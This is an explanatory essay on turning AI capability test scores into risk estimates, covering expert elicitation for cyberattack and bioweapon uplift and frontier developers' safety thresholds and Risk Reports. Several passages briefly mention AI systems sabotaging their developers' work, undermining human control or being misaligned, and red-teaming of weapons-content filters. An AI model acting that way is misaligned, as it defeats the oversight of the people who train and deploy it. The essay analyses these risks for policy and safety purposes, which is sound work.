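A 10% chance that a model has crossed a threshold is not enough to estimate the expected harm, since one company's threshold may mark a far greater risk than another's. That estimate requires converting test scores into the likelihood and severity of harm. Nuclear engineers have made such estimates for half a century. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw inspiration from the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them.

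There is no agreed method for AI yet. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models calls for companies to model risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what those methods are.

### From clue scores to undeserved prizes

The crossword editor already has a risk model in which about 100 people a week try to cheat. Each gets a correct grid from the AI with probability *p* and enters the prize draw. She will accept at most one undeserved prize a year.

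Next she chooses the step that her test can help her estimate. Clue scores are evidence about *p* but not about the number of cheats, which she has to estimate another way, perhaps from suspicious entries in past years.

She then needs a curve from the score to *p*. Her older models completed one grid in five at about 70 clues out of 100. Suppose that they completed half as many for every 10 clues fewer, so that a score of *x* gives

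*p* = 0.2 × 2^((*x* − 70)/10)

The new model's score of 54 gives a *p* of 0.066. With that value, her risk model predicts 0.34 undeserved prizes a year, or about one every three years.

That figure rests on three uncertain quantities. The 95% interval for the clue score runs from 44 to 64. Suppose that models with the same clue score can fall anywhere from half to twice the curve's value, and that the number of cheats could be anywhere from a third of her guess to three times it. A Monte Carlo simulation combines these uncertainties by drawing a random value for each quantity from its range, calculating the result, and repeating this thousands of times.

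The last step is to report the whole distribution. If the three errors are independent, the median is 0.34 undeserved prizes a year, the average is 0.45, and the 95% range runs from 0.08 to 1.4. The true figure has about a 7% chance of exceeding her limit of one. More than half of the uncertainty comes from how many readers cheat and only about a fifth from the clue test, so she would do better to find out how many cheat than to test another hundred clues, which would hardly narrow the range.

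### Why an uncertain score raises the expected risk

The average in her report is higher than the median because the risk curve gets steeper as scores rise. Suppose a risk is 1% at a score of 60 and doubles every 10 points. An evaluator measures a model at 60, with a standard deviation of 10. If the true score is 50, the risk is 0.5%, and if it is 70, the risk is 2%. These two scores are equally likely, and the average of their risks is 1.25%. This is higher than the 1% risk at 60 because an error upwards adds more risk than an equal error downwards removes.

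Averaged over the whole bell curve, the expected risk is about 27% above the risk at exactly 60. In general, if the risk doubles every *d* points and the score has a standard deviation of *s*, the evaluator should multiply the risk at the measured score by

e^((*s* ln 2 / *d*)² / 2)

With a standard deviation of 5, the expected risk is only 6% higher than the risk at the measured score. With 20, it is 2.6 times as high. An evaluator who reads the risk off the curve will therefore understate it, and by more when the test is less precise. Where the curve flattens out near its top, she will overstate it instead.

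A pass-fail verdict implies a step curve instead, with one risk for every score below the cut-off and another for every score above it. Suppose the cut-off is 60 and models' scores are spread evenly between 40 and 80. The best single estimate for each side is then its average risk, which is 0.54% below the cut-off and 2.2% above it.

| Score | Risk on the doubling curve | Risk implied by the verdict |
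|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.25% | 0.54% |
| 59 | 0.93% | 0.54% |
| 61 | 1.07% | 2.2% |
| 80 | 4% | 2.2% |

Between scores of 59 and 61, the doubling curve rises by 15%, while the step rises fourfold. Allowing for measurement error removes most of that jump, because a model measured at 59 has nearly an even chance of a true score above 60. But the two estimates still differ at high scores. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, a model measured at 80 has an expected risk of about 5.1% on the doubling curve and only 2.1% on the step.

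The relationship between score and risk is sometimes a step. If an attack depends on one skill that models either have or lack, the risk may jump when a model acquires it. An evaluator who believes this should say so and estimate the risk both with and without the skill, since a pass-fail result alone doesn't include those estimates.

### Experts estimate one step of an attack

The editor could use older models to fit her curve. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely have a record of the harm done at each score, so they ask experts to estimate the points on the curve. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for a cyberattack in which a criminal group tricks its way into a large company's systems, installs malware and steals data or money. Their risk model has six parts, including the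 number of such groups and the damage from each successful attack. The experts estimated only one, the probability that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware.

For the score, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition challenges, each with the time the fastest human team took to solve it. They chose five, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it were the hardest task their AI model could solve. Forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

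The researchers invited twenty experts, and eleven accepted. Only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people who had misinterpreted what they were asked. The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise the criminals' chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

The wide range at the top comes largely from a split between two discussion groups. On the fourth task, which had taken the fastest team about four hours, the three experts in one group gave final answers of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both experts in the other group gave 33%. The first group expected about four times as much uplift over the 25% baseline as the second. The five answers average 48%, but no expert gave an answer between 33% and 55%.

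The first group thought that many criminal groups have little technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that can solve such hard problems. The second group thought that competition challenges are tidy and self-contained, while real malware has to work in a messy environment, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. Neither more clues nor more hacking challenges would settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the real step more closely, such as uplift trials.

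The discussions also make the answers less independent than five separate opinions. They may still have been useful, since one expert lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after talking to the others. Because the tasks came in order of difficulty, some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each one, and 15 minutes per task left them little time to question that tendency.

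### Nine complete attacks

Later in the year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the method from one step to whole attacks. They built nine risk models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each one,

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

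An attacker has to get through every stage of an attack, such as entering the network and gaining control of more of it, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Small improvements at each stage therefore multiply. If an attack has five stages and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, about 3% of attempts succeed. With a 60% chance at each, about 8% do.

The researchers first estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, using published data about cybercrime, case studies and expert review. They then linked the factors to scores on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), uses expert estimates of each factor's value at five levels of capability. A formula that calculated the risk directly from a model's capabilities would be ideal.

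This is a lot of work. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to provide estimates for one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels, for a total of 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. After a group discussion, they went through the estimates again. To cover all nine risk models, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

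A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the answers. Each run picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's ranges, because an expert's errors may all be in the same direction. If four factors are each uncertain by 2x in either direction, their product is uncertain by 4x when the errors are independent and by 16x when they are all in the same direction.

In seven of the nine risk models, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. An AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks would raise the estimate significantly further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage, and publish them so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

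The two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, show how the method can mislead. In both, estimated damage fell when attackers used AI. The simulated experts did suggest that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. The baseline had a long upper tail that raised its average, so cutting off the tail lowered the expected damage even when the experts foresaw little change. This is the reverse of the doubling example, where the same arithmetic added 27% to the risk.

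Human and simulated experts both made estimates for the ransomware attacks on small firms, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. When these estimates were multiplied together, the two groups' results for the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

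The human answers in this comparison should not be treated as the truth. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of capability. We would also expect experts to give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was as high as 0.8 for some experts but only 0.08 for one, which suggests that some were much better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

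### From laboratory skill to epidemics

For biology, forecasters have drawn a curve that starts from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with people instead of from a benchmark. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Three months later, 65 of them took a second survey with access to the results.

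The forecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. They gave estimates for different results in an imagined repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI completed the three core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The forecast rises almost linearly, by about 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of novices who succeed.

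In the real trial, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the success rate. On this curve, that interval corresponds to an outbreak risk of about 0.24% to 0.45%. The forecasters differed far more. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Their forecasts were considerably closer together in the second survey, but a larger trial would still mainly have reduced the uncertainty about the success rate, which was smaller than the disagreement among forecasters.

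The forecasters had also predicted the trial's results. Their median prediction was that 27% of novices with AI would succeed, about five times the actual 5.2%. The superforecasters came closest, with 16%, while the virologists, who know the work best, predicted 40%. After seeing the results, 26 people lowered their estimate of the probability of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

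Those answers are not very consistent with each other. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices to succeed and put the risk of an outbreak at 0.3%. On the curve, a 27% success rate corresponds to a risk of about 0.75%. The medians of separate questions don't have to agree, but the mismatch is a reason to doubt that people would react to real results the way they react to hypothetical ones.

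*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) explicitly models the risk of an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. Its six parameters cover how many people could carry out such an attack, how many would try, how likely an attack would be to cause an epidemic, and how many people might die. Two test results connect the model to AI. In one, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can complete a virology procedure in a trial. In the other, a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

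If models reached both levels and nobody added safeguards, Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The number of people able to carry out an attack would rise elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the people who gain the ability belong to groups that are less likely to try.

Another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how the risk would change if AI models had several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

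| Source of the estimate | Event | Yearly chance without the new capability | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 forecasters (Parry and colleagues) | Outbreak caused by people, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 46 experts (*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*) | Epidemic caused by people, 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
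| Righetti | Epidemic from an attack by one person or a very small group | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 11 reviewers of Righetti's model | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The medians are surprisingly close, but they are not independent. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey of 77 forecasters and helped with Righetti's review, and Righetti used the survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters to check some of the model's figures. The estimates also cover different events, so they should not agree exactly.

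The ratio between the two columns may be more reliable than the figures in either column. Righetti's two intervals overlap widely, but much of the uncertainty is about quantities used in both estimates. If an attack is only half as likely to cause an epidemic as Righetti thinks, both estimates halve and the ratio stays at about seven. The ratio is enough to show that one model is more dangerous than another, but an evaluator needs to know the absolute risk to compare it with a fixed limit.

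### False precision and the end of the curve

The editor could run a million simulated cases instead of Righetti's 100,000, but that would only calculate the consequences of her assumptions more precisely. Her risk model leaves out the possibility that someone sets up a website to publish the AI's completed grids. If someone did, one success would produce hundreds of correct entries, and her range of 0.08 to 1.4 prizes a year would be quite wrong. She would do better to write "about one every three years" instead of 0.34, and to list what she left out. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework in which assessors report bands of risk along with their assumptions, which at least avoids unwarranted decimal places.

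Curves are also unreliable beyond the scores used to fit them. The editor's formula works well enough for scores around 54, but for a model that solves all 100 clues it gives a *p* of 1.6, or a 160% chance of completing the grid. The true curve has to flatten at some point, but her data can't show where if none of her older models scored above 75.

The experts in the cyberattack studies faced this problem from the start because they were estimating the effects of models that did not yet exist. In the ransomware study, their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers diverged more as the benchmark tasks got harder. Once a model can solve the hardest task, the curve stays at its top value, so a better model gets the same estimate. Murray and colleagues also lacked suitable benchmarks for steps such as deceiving employees, so they based those estimates on coding and hacking tasks,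 which do not measure such steps.

Attackers also change their methods. One well-known ransomware group used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. Such shifts change how much damage an attack does and what skills it requires, so someone has to keep re-estimating the curve even if the benchmark stays the same.

### A biased estimate and a late alarm

So far we have treated the score as uncertain but right on average. If the tests tend to miss what a model can do, estimates based on them will be too low. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, studied this with a mathematical model and simulations. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5, and let AI systems become one unit more dangerous at each time step. A system always fails tests above its true level and sometimes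 fails tests below it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the system has passed a test.

If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per unit of the scale, the chance that the estimate is more than *g* units too low is e^(−*kg*). Once the system is well above the bottom of the scale, the average shortfall is about 1/*k*.

Bova and colleagues distinguish between a biased estimate, which leads evaluators to think systems are less dangerous than they are, and a late alarm, which comes after a system has already crossed the threshold. With good tests (a *k* of 2), the estimate is half a unit too low on average and the alarm comes half a time step late. With a quarter of that detection rate, the estimate is two units too low and the alarm comes about one and a half steps late or, in nearly one case in ten, not at all.

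Uneven testing can make one failure much worse than the other. When the researchers reduced the detection rate to 0.1 above level 6, just past the threshold, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rose to about 10% with the good tests and 40% with the poor ones. They also swapped the rates, leaving hardly any testing below level 6. With good tests above that level, the alarm still came, about one step later than with even testing. But until then, evaluators had almost no idea how dangerous systems were, so they had no warning that systems were approaching the threshold.

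A company that wants only a pass-fail verdict might accept that second arrangement, but it would be useless for estimating risk, which requires tests along the whole scale. If each one-unit increase in danger doubled the risk, an estimate two units too low would understate the risk by a factor of four.

These numbers are purely illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms. It does not indicate how late real tests are. Its practical lesson is to fund some tests near the level that models have reached and others well above the threshold.

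### Whether to act on such estimates

Koessler and colleagues argue that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to replace capability thresholds. There are few past incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A company could exploit this uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate that looks rigorous. They write that the results of capability tests are "significantly less uncertain".

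The published attempts support these points. Two groups of experts differed fourfold on the uplift at one step of an attack, and human and simulated experts could differ more than tenfold on the total. The middle half of the biology forecasts spanned a 200-fold range. Bova and colleagues modeled a capability threshold rather than a risk threshold because data on harm are scarce.

AI companies have also admitted that the link between scores and harm is weak. Anthropic has described a "zone of ambiguity", and Google DeepMind has said that it has to test substitutes for the real thing. In a 2024 post that Righetti cites, OpenAI said it had been difficult to translate test results into a calibrated risk threshold. None of the companies quantified the uncertainty in these statements.

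But a capability threshold also depends on a score-to-risk curve, even if nobody has written it down. A company that sets its cut-off at 60 instead of 40 is assuming that the risk from a model scoring 50 is acceptable. If that assumption is doubtful, so is the cut-off. Suppose that risk doubles every 10 points and that the estimate behind the cut-off could be ten times too high or too low. The right cut-off could then be about 33 points away, as low as 27 or as high as 93. The test result may be much more certain than a risk estimate, but the claim that a model scoring 55 is safe enough to release is not.

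This reply supports publishing the curve, but it is a weaker argument for basing decisions on risk estimates. A company can place a cut-off without knowing the whole curve, which it would need to estimate every model's risk. It only needs to know where the curve reaches the company's risk limit, and it can set the cut-off low to allow for error. A cut-off fixed in advance is also harder to manipulate than a new risk estimate for each model, because the people making the estimate know which answer would let them release the model.

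Companies could reduce that last problem by fixing the curve in advance too. Murray and colleagues designed theirs to stay the same across AI models, so that a new benchmark score gives a new estimate without further judgement. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps, so that no one person can steer the overall estimate.

A rough estimate can be enough to show that a risk exceeds a limit when the two are far apart. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. In Righetti's scenario without added safeguards, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.85 percentage points, which is 8,500 times the most lenient of those limits. The comparison is loose, because the limits apply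 to hazards such as transporting dangerous goods, and society might accept more risk from a technology with greater benefits. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the risk would still exceed all of those limits.

When the estimated risk is near the limit, the same hundredfold error would make the estimate almost useless for a decision, and the capability threshold is the better guide. A company can still publish the estimate next to the pass-fail result. If a model scores below the threshold but its estimated risk is above the limit, either the threshold or the curve is wrong, and the company should find out which before releasing the model.

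## Tying safeguards to graded evidence

Whether a company relies on a capability threshold or a risk estimate, it still has to decide which safeguards to apply. Suppose that a safeguard costs *C*, and that it averts a loss *L* if the model has the dangerous capability. If the probability of the capability is *p*, going without the safeguard costs *pL* on average. The safeguard is therefore worth applying when

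*p* > *C*/*L*

Phoning her prize-winners would cost the crossword editor £1,000 a year. If the model can complete grids, she expects the calls to save her £20,000 in prizes and lost readers, so *C*/*L* is 5%. She still expects one new model in ten to be capable, with average scores of 70 for capable models and 50 for incapable ones and a standard deviation of 10. The chance that a model is capable then reaches 5% at a score of about 56, so she should phone her winners from 56 upwards instead of 60. If *q* is the chance before the test, the best cut-off is

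60 + 5 ln[ (*C* / (*L* − *C*)) × ((1 − *q*) / *q*) ]

The 60 is the midpoint between the two averages, and the 5 is the variance of the scores divided by the gap between the averages.

Calls and losses together cost her an average of £544 per model with the cut-off at 60 and £500 with it at 56. Always phoning would cost £1,000, and never phoning would cost £2,000. Most of the saving comes from putting the cut-off in roughly the right place, and moving it four points either way makes little difference.

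As long as a higher score always means a higher probability, this decision needs only a single cut-off. If the editor told her assistant only whether the score reached 56, he would make the same choice as if he knew the exact score. The same cut-off would not work for other newspapers, because their costs and expectations differ.

| Who decides | Cost as a share of the loss averted | Chance before the test | Best cut-off |
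|---|---|---|---|
| The editor | 5% | 10% | 56 |
| A rival with a much larger prize | 1% | 10% | 48 |
| A rival with a small prize | 20% | 10% | 64 |
| A rival who expects the model to be good | 5% | 30% | 50 |
| A rival who doubts that AI can solve cryptic clues | 5% | 2% | 65 |

When a model scores 54, two of the four rivals should act but the editor should not. If she tells them only that it scored "below 56", they can't tell which of them should act.

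The rule also explains why a company and the public can disagree about safeguards even when they agree about the probability. If honest entrants bear nine tenths of the loss and the editor counts only her own tenth, her *C*/*L* rises to 50% and her cut-off to 71. The cut-off also depends on how well the safeguard works, because *L* is only the loss it averts. If the calls catch half the cheats, they save £10,000 and the best cut-off goes back up to 60. Before accepting that higher cut-off, she should look for a safeguard that works better for the same money.

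### Why commit to a trigger in advance

If a company calculates a good cut-off but doesn't commit to it, it will weigh each result already knowing which answer it wants. At a score of 58, the editor puts the chance that the model is capable at 7%, so under her 5% rule she has to phone. If she now decides that only one new model in twenty is capable, instead of one in ten, the chance falls to about 3% and she can skip the calls. Nobody could prove the new figure wrong. If she had committed to the cut-off before the test, she would have had to break a promise to skip them.

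A fixed trigger also gives safety staff grounds to ask the rest of the company for help. Anthropic hoped its first policy would work as an internal "forcing function" by making safeguards a requirement for launching a model, and it says this happened. To meet its Level 3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers, filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but its claim is more credible because the same announcement admits that other parts of the policy failed.

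Outsiders can check fixed rules more easily than rules that leave room for judgment. In October 2024, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of its policy in the first year. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and one round finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anyone with the dates could have spotted the missed deadline, which would have been impossible if the policy had only promised to test "when appropriate."

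Finally, other companies and governments can copy a public trigger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require such frameworks. Anthropic's thresholds sent no clear signal of danger because of the "zone of ambiguity". A cut-off on a public test would have been clearer but less directly tied to the harm, so governments might reasonably have asked why a test score should worry them.

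### Cliffs, near misses and slow climbs

The usual complaint about a fixed trigger is that it treats nearly identical evidence very differently. If the trigger is 60, a model that scores 59 gets no safeguards and one that scores 61 gets all of them.

A hard cut-off does little harm if it is well placed and controls only one safeguard. At that score, the safeguard is worth about as much as it costs, so leaving it off a model just below the cut-off loses little. The harm is greater when the cut-off is in the wrong place or controls several safeguards at once. Some of those safeguards may be so cheap that the company should have adopted them at a score of 45, while others may be too expensive to justify below 70.

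A large bundle of safeguards also gives a company a strong reason to stay just below the line. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic gave this as one justification for rewriting its policy in 2026. Higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them. Without committing fraud, a team whose model scores 58 against a line of 60 may stop looking for better prompts, which a team whose model scores 40 has no reason to do. If the company publishes its scores, outsiders can at least notice when several models in a row score 57, 58 or 59.

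A fixed trigger also does not respond to a steady rise in scores. If risk doubles every 10 points, it grows 14-fold as a series of models climbs from 20 to 58 and another 12-fold as the series later climbs from 62 to 98, with no change in safeguards during either climb.

Triggers tied to particular tests also go out of date. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that the company began to loosen its triggers well before 2026. Its 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance and a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold. It dropped the sixfold figure because the science could not support a precise buffer. Both reasons are sound, but the changes replaced rules that outsiders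 could check with judgments made by the company.

### Several tiers

The *C*/*L* rule gives every safeguard its own cut-off. The editor might consider three.

| Safeguard | Cost as a share of the extra loss averted | Apply from a score of |
|---|---|---|
| Email winners and ask them to explain one clue | 1% | 48 |
| Phone winners | 5% | 56 |
| Suspend the prize | 50% | 71 |

For each row, she counts only the loss that remains after the cheaper safeguards are in place. Safeguards are added in three small steps instead of all at once, so a company that lowers a score by a few points avoids one safeguard instead of all of them. But the company also has to defend three thresholds and reach three verdicts.

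By contrast, OpenAI dropped its low and medium levels in April 2025. Under its earlier policy, it could release a model rated low or medium, but not one still rated high after safeguards. Both lower ratings led to the same decision, so OpenAI was right that removing them changed no safeguard. Critics objected that a chart of ratings in each area had let outsiders follow a model's progress and ask how dangerous "medium" was. They were right that the levels were informative, but nearly every capable model would soon have been rated at least medium, so publishing the scores would help outsiders more than bringing back the labels.

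In April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a Tracked Capability Level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks that cause "significant but not severe" harm. The Critical Capability Level above it concerns severe harm. At both levels, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and an internal body must accept that risk before the model is released outside the company. Only the higher level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

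This reserves the most demanding analysis for the worst dangers. Google does not yet have such a tier for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation, only the higher level. It also recommends stronger protection against theft as models become more able to speed up AI research, up to the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Google may accept less protection if similar models from other companies have weaker security, so even a clear tier does not guarantee a particular safeguard.

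A 2026 proposal for biology would keep thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2, which covers novel weapons, as red lines and add warning levels below them. Each level would depend on something a company can measure at one step of the process, such as how long novices take in an uplift trial or how often someone has to correct the model. The company would say in advance which results trigger which safeguards, so evidence of partial progress would count as a reason to act.

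The eight-step process from earlier, in which each test is wrong 10% of the time, shows how much this could help. A company that waits for all eight tests to come back positive misses 57% of the models that can help with every step. If the company instead sets a warning level at six positive tests, it misses only 4% of them, and a model that can help with just four steps triggers the warning only about 4% of the time. A model that can help with seven steps usually triggers it too, which would be a false alarm for the red line but is what the warning level is meant to catch. Someone still has to choose the steps and justify the numbers, and tests that share a weakness would do worse than these independent ones.

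Under the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models, signatories define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities and sometimes also on a model's tendencies or on risk estimates. At least one tier has to lie beyond what the model has reached. Signatories also add a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that people get around. If the editor thinks a cheat with better tools could add 8 points to the model's score, she would lower her cut-off from 56 to 48. Companies choose their own tiers and margins, so two signatories could treat the same score differently. Publishing the scores would let people see when that happens.

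### A trigger on the probability of a crossing

A company could promise to act once the chance that a model has crossed the threshold reaches, say, 5%, instead of setting a cut-off score on a test. This would apply the *C*/*L* rule directly. The 5% stays the same when an old test saturates and a new one replaces it. The company can also combine evidence from a clue test, a trial with novices and the opinions of experts, none of which would be enough alone.

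Some existing triggers work like this but don't specify a number. Google applies its Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness when it "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that could "plausibly" sabotage the work of the company that uses them, for example by manipulating how it trains their successors. Such wording requires a company to act before it has proof. But one assessor might call a 1% chance plausible and another might require 20%, so an outsider can't tell when the company should have acted.

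Adding a number would fix that, but the company could still adjust its assumptions once it knows the score, as the editor did at 58. It can reduce this problem by publishing its starting probability before the test, or by asking outsiders to make the estimate. If it asks outsiders, it also has to decide in advance how to combine their answers. If three assessors say 2%, 4% and 12%, the average is 6%, which would require safeguards, while the median is 4%, which would not.

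### A trigger on the rate of progress

A rapid rise can be worrying at any score, because it leaves less time to prepare. Google says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is fast enough to use up its safety buffer. But a company should be careful about inferring a rate of progress from only two results. If two equally able models each attempt a different set of a hundred clues, the newer one will score at least 8 points higher by luck alone about one time in eight.

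Anthropic uses a rate of progress as a threshold because it worries that AI systems could take over so much AI research that every other danger arrives much sooner. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower threshold because it would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

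Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, spelled out how to calculate a doubling in the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year companies use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic would count the threshold as crossed if it saw or expected progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and if automated research was a plausible cause. It would also do so if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

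The comparison with a world without AI help soon caused problems. Suppose progress would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. Ninefold growth is two threefold gains in the same year, so the tools have doubled the rate, and the company could well have counted this as a crossing under the April wording. In July, version 3.4 excluded such cases. Anthropic explained that if the overall rate is constant or slowing, there may be good reason to expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

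The July definition fits Anthropic's stated worry about runaway acceleration. But a company could depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold, if something else was slowing that progress. A doubled rate also takes months to observe, while each month brings more progress than before. Anthropic partly deals with this by also counting a doubling that it expects, but that expectation is again a judgement.

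### Anthropic's move to Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite replaced much of that commitment with regular reporting.

Anthropic had stopped relying on one of its triggers two weeks before the rewrite. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this line, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for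 every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Whether the model had crossed the line then mattered less, because the analysis no longer depended on it.

Anthropic's new policy keeps capability thresholds but divides the measures tied to them into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping at least its Level 3 safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, including security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the second list if other companies don't.

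Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Each report must include the test results, the safeguards, the risk that remains for each threat, and the company's reasons for believing that the benefits justify that risk. It must also state whether Anthropic believes a model has crossed a threshold, so the pass-fail verdict is still reported, but as one part of a fuller assessment. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to the risks that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

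These reports are more graded than a pass-fail verdict, but they are not always precise. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in a model as "very unlikely", and says that if it did exist, the resulting catastrophe is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 60%, and another takes them to mean 10% and 55%. The chance that such misalignment exists and the catastrophe is not mitigated is then 0.4% for the first reader and 4.5% for the second. With a *C*/*L* of 1%, they would reach opposite decisions from the same wording.

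Alongside the reports, Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it calls ambitious but does not treat as binding. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal with an automated system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Other goals were less demanding. In April, Anthropic marked the goal of launching its "moonshot" security projects as complete, which shows only that the projects started, not that they will work, and replaced it with more detailed goals.

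The policy has changed four more times since February. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from the public version of a report, but it only has to give the full text to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Outside review is mandatory only if the Trust requests it, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

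### Did graded judgement weaken the commitment?

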